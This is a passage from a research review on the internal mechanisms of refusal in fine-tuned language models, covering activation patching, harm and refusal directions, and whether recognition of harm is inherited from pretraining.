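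Patching within the trained models suggested that training on reasoning chains makes the decision depend more on MLP blocks. In Llama, the largest effect after supervised training came from an attention head, L30H25, which opposed refusal. After training on reasoning chains, it came from the MLP block in layer 31, which strongly promoted refusal. MLP blocks also dominated in Gemma after training on reasoning chains. But in Qwen3 they dominated under all three methods, and the reasoning-trained version differed in that its layer 31 block opposed refusal.

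Two differences in the set-up make it harder to attribute these patterns to the training method alone. The ORPO runs used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while both kinds of supervised training used the same 20,000. The reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen3 models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so at the end of the prompt they are about to begin an analysis whether or not the request is harmful. That position may therefore contain less of the decision to refuse, and their directions could differ partly because the decision happens later in the text.

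The ranking of components is also less reliable in some models than in others. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompt pairs for Gemma, the new rankings correlated with the original at an average of 0.93 after training on reasoning chains, but only 0.45 after ordinary supervised training and 0.39 after ORPO. Many components in the last two versions had similar effects, so small differences between samples could change their order.

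### What patching the trained models can't say about origin

Nguyen and colleagues infer that pretraining had already embedded concepts of harm, because patching the first layer affected refusal in eight of the nine trained models. But patching an early layer should have this effect wherever the concepts came from. The residual stream there contains little more than the words of the prompt, so replacing it with the stream from another prompt is almost the same as replacing the prompt. The response would change in any model that distinguishes the two prompts, including one trained from random weights only on examples of refusal.

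The early effect therefore shows where in the network the difference between the prompts is available. Neither this effect nor the large effects in late layers show when in training the model learned to use that difference.

A better clue is that L30H25 opposed refusal in all three trained versions of Llama, with effects of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15. Three separate training runs would be unlikely to give the same head this role by chance, so the original model probably made it suitable in some way. But as with the two sibling models in Fetterman's study, each run might have completed the route independently. Patching the same head in the original model, which was available here, could have settled the question.

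Nguyen and colleagues call Qwen3-8B a base model in their comparison but also describe it as a reasoning model. Before they trained it, it gave about half as many harmful answers as the other two models and refused many more safe prompts. It had probably already received some safety training, so a route inherited from this checkpoint may not have come from pretraining.

### Is recognition inherited and refusal reshaped?

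One way to reconcile these studies is to suppose that chat models inherit the recognition of harm and that fine-tuning reshapes refusal. To test this, researchers have to separate recognition from refusal inside the model. The usual refusal direction can't separate them, because a chat model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts.

Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation of harm, found at the last token of the user's request, from the representation of refusal. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work. Zhao and colleagues ask the model whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. Strengthening a representation of harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", but strengthening a direction that only produces refusals should not, because "Certainly"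 typically begins a helpful answer. Like the prompts with swapped rules, this test assigns different words to the judgement and the usual response.

Park and colleagues used this test on three chat models and 11 categories of harm. For each category, they computed a direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, then removed the part it shared with a general direction for harm:

```
category residual = v_category - (v_category · g) g
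```

Here *g* is the general direction scaled to a length of 1. In Qwen2.5, adding the residual for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals 1.0% of the time. The residual for illegal activity raised that share by 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1% of the time. Judging harm and refusing must therefore be at least partly separate steps, since a larger rise in harmful judgements didn't always produce more refusals.

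The order of the categories was also more consistent across models for judgements of harm (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97) than for refusals (0.59 to 0.80). We would expect this if the models learned about harm from similar pretraining data and learned to refuse from their developers' different fine-tuning data. But all three had already received chat training, and similar safety data could also have produced similar judgements. The study supports treating judging harm and refusing as two steps, but it does not show where either came from.

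The evidence that fine-tuned models inherited their ability to recognize harmful requests comes mainly from base models that refused harmful requests far more often than harmless ones. These results also show that some base models could already refuse. For recent models such as Gemma 2 9B, it is therefore more accurate to say that fine-tuning reshaped refusal than that it created it. The evidence from older base models is less clear.

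Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents harm, so "recognition inherited" is too strong if it means that fine-tuning leaves recognition unchanged. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning can rotate representations related to harm by an average of 54.4° (a cosine similarity of about 0.58). A method designed to preserve safety reduced the rotation to 20.4° (about 0.94). As with the refusal direction, a rotation doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to recognise harm.

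Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that two chat models could compute a refusal signal without expressing it. This suggests a third, later step that fine-tuning could also have changed.

Cross-model patching could test more directly where the chat model's ability to recognize harmful requests came from. The researcher would copy the base model's activations at the request tokens into the chat model, then let the chat model process the formatting tokens that follow. If the patched model still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, the base model's representation would be enough for recognition. The key-value cache study suggests that such swaps can work for refusal, since a learned tendency to refuse harmless requests transferred with the cache. A failed transfer would be as ambiguous as in other cross-model patching.
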